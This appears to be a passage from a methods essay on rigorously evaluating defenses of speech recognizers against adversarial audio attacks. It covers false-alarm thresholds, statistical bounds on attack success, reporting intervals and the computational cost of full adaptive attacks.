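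A test of a detector also needs a fixed false-alarm rate. The area under the curve (AUC) averages over all thresholds, but a product uses only one. If SpeedCheck's threshold flags 1% of ordinary messages, someone who receives 50 messages a day will get a false alarm about every two days. Setting this threshold takes more data than the attack does. With 2,000 ordinary messages, 1% is 20 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. These messages should be separate from the attacked ones.

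Small samples are a bigger problem when an attack fails. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An attack that fails on all 100 recordings could still have a true success rate of about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 recordings, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even a low rate matters because an attacker who can choose among many recordings needs only one that works. Testing ten target phrases on each of ten recordings doesn't count as 100 independent attempts, because some recordings are easier to attack than others.

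The formula covers only chance in the choice of recordings. It says nothing about a better attack, which might succeed on all of them.

Average WER can also be imprecise. Prescott and colleagues report 95% intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling their recordings. For most of their adaptive attacks, the interval is within about two points of the average, but for one attack on Whisper with MP3 compression, the average is 104.7%, plus or minus 17.2 points, even with 500 recordings. A few very long wrong transcripts probably widened that interval, and the median would be less sensitive to them.

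Finally, the evaluator should release the code, the trained models, the attack settings and the attacked audio. Others can then listen to the audio and check that every perturbation stays within the limit.

### Which steps carry over from images

Averaging over randomness, checking for convergence, comparing with random noise and reporting each example separately work the same way for speech as for images. The loss and the stand-in gradients need more care because they have to suit each recognizer and defense. Nobody seems to have systematically measured how often an attack on a defended recognizer fails only because its loss doesn't match the decoder.

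Other steps need new research. The listening tests suggest that no single number would work as a standard perturbation budget for speech. Researchers also lack a strong gradient-free attack for full sentences, a standard way to test playback in real rooms, and a version of the planted-example test that works on transcripts.

### Cost

The obvious objection is that most speech groups can't afford all this. The main cost is roughly

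$$\text{steps} \times \text{random draws} \times \text{recordings} \times \text{starting points}$$

Each SpeedCheck step runs the recognizer on 64 altered copies and the original message, so the full attack takes 4,000 × 65 × 100 × 3 = 78 million runs, each with a gradient. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten recordings at once on one graphics card, which cut the time for up to 5,000 steps from about an hour to a few minutes per example. At that speed, about 0.07 seconds per run, SpeedCheck's test would take 65 days, and the weak attack in the table's second row would take four hours. Newer cards are faster, but newer recognizers are often larger.

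Researchers already scale back their tests to save computation. Prescott and colleagues, for example, halved the number of recordings for their adaptive attacks and tested BPDA at three budgets instead of five.

A group that is short of computing time should cut the number of recordings before it cuts the attack's steps or random draws. Using fewer recordings makes the result less certain, but it doesn't favor the defense, and readers can see the uncertainty. If the attack fails on all 20 recordings, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Using fewer steps or random draws weakens the attack and makes the defense look better, by an amount that nobody can calculate from the results.

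The evaluator can also save the full attack for recordings that survive a smaller one. Against SpeedCheck, an attack with 16 random speeds and 1,000 steps breaks 51 messages. The evaluator then runs the full attack on the other 49, and adds two more starting points only for the 16 or so that are still unbroken. This takes about 23 million runs, or 19 days on the old card, instead of 78 million. These figures are for a test at one budget, and measuring the curve of success against budget would take more runs. A weak defense will fail early and need little computation, so the longest tests will be of defenses that might be worth the effort.

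The amount of computation an attack needs is also a poor argument that a defense is secure, because a criminal may need to attack only one message, not the 100 an evaluator has to attack. Attacking one message from one starting point takes 260,000 runs, or about five hours on the old card.

Some small groups will still lack the computing power to run the full test. They can publish a narrower claim, such as "no successes on 50 recordings after 1,000 steps with 16 draws", and release their code so that others with more computing power can continue the attack.
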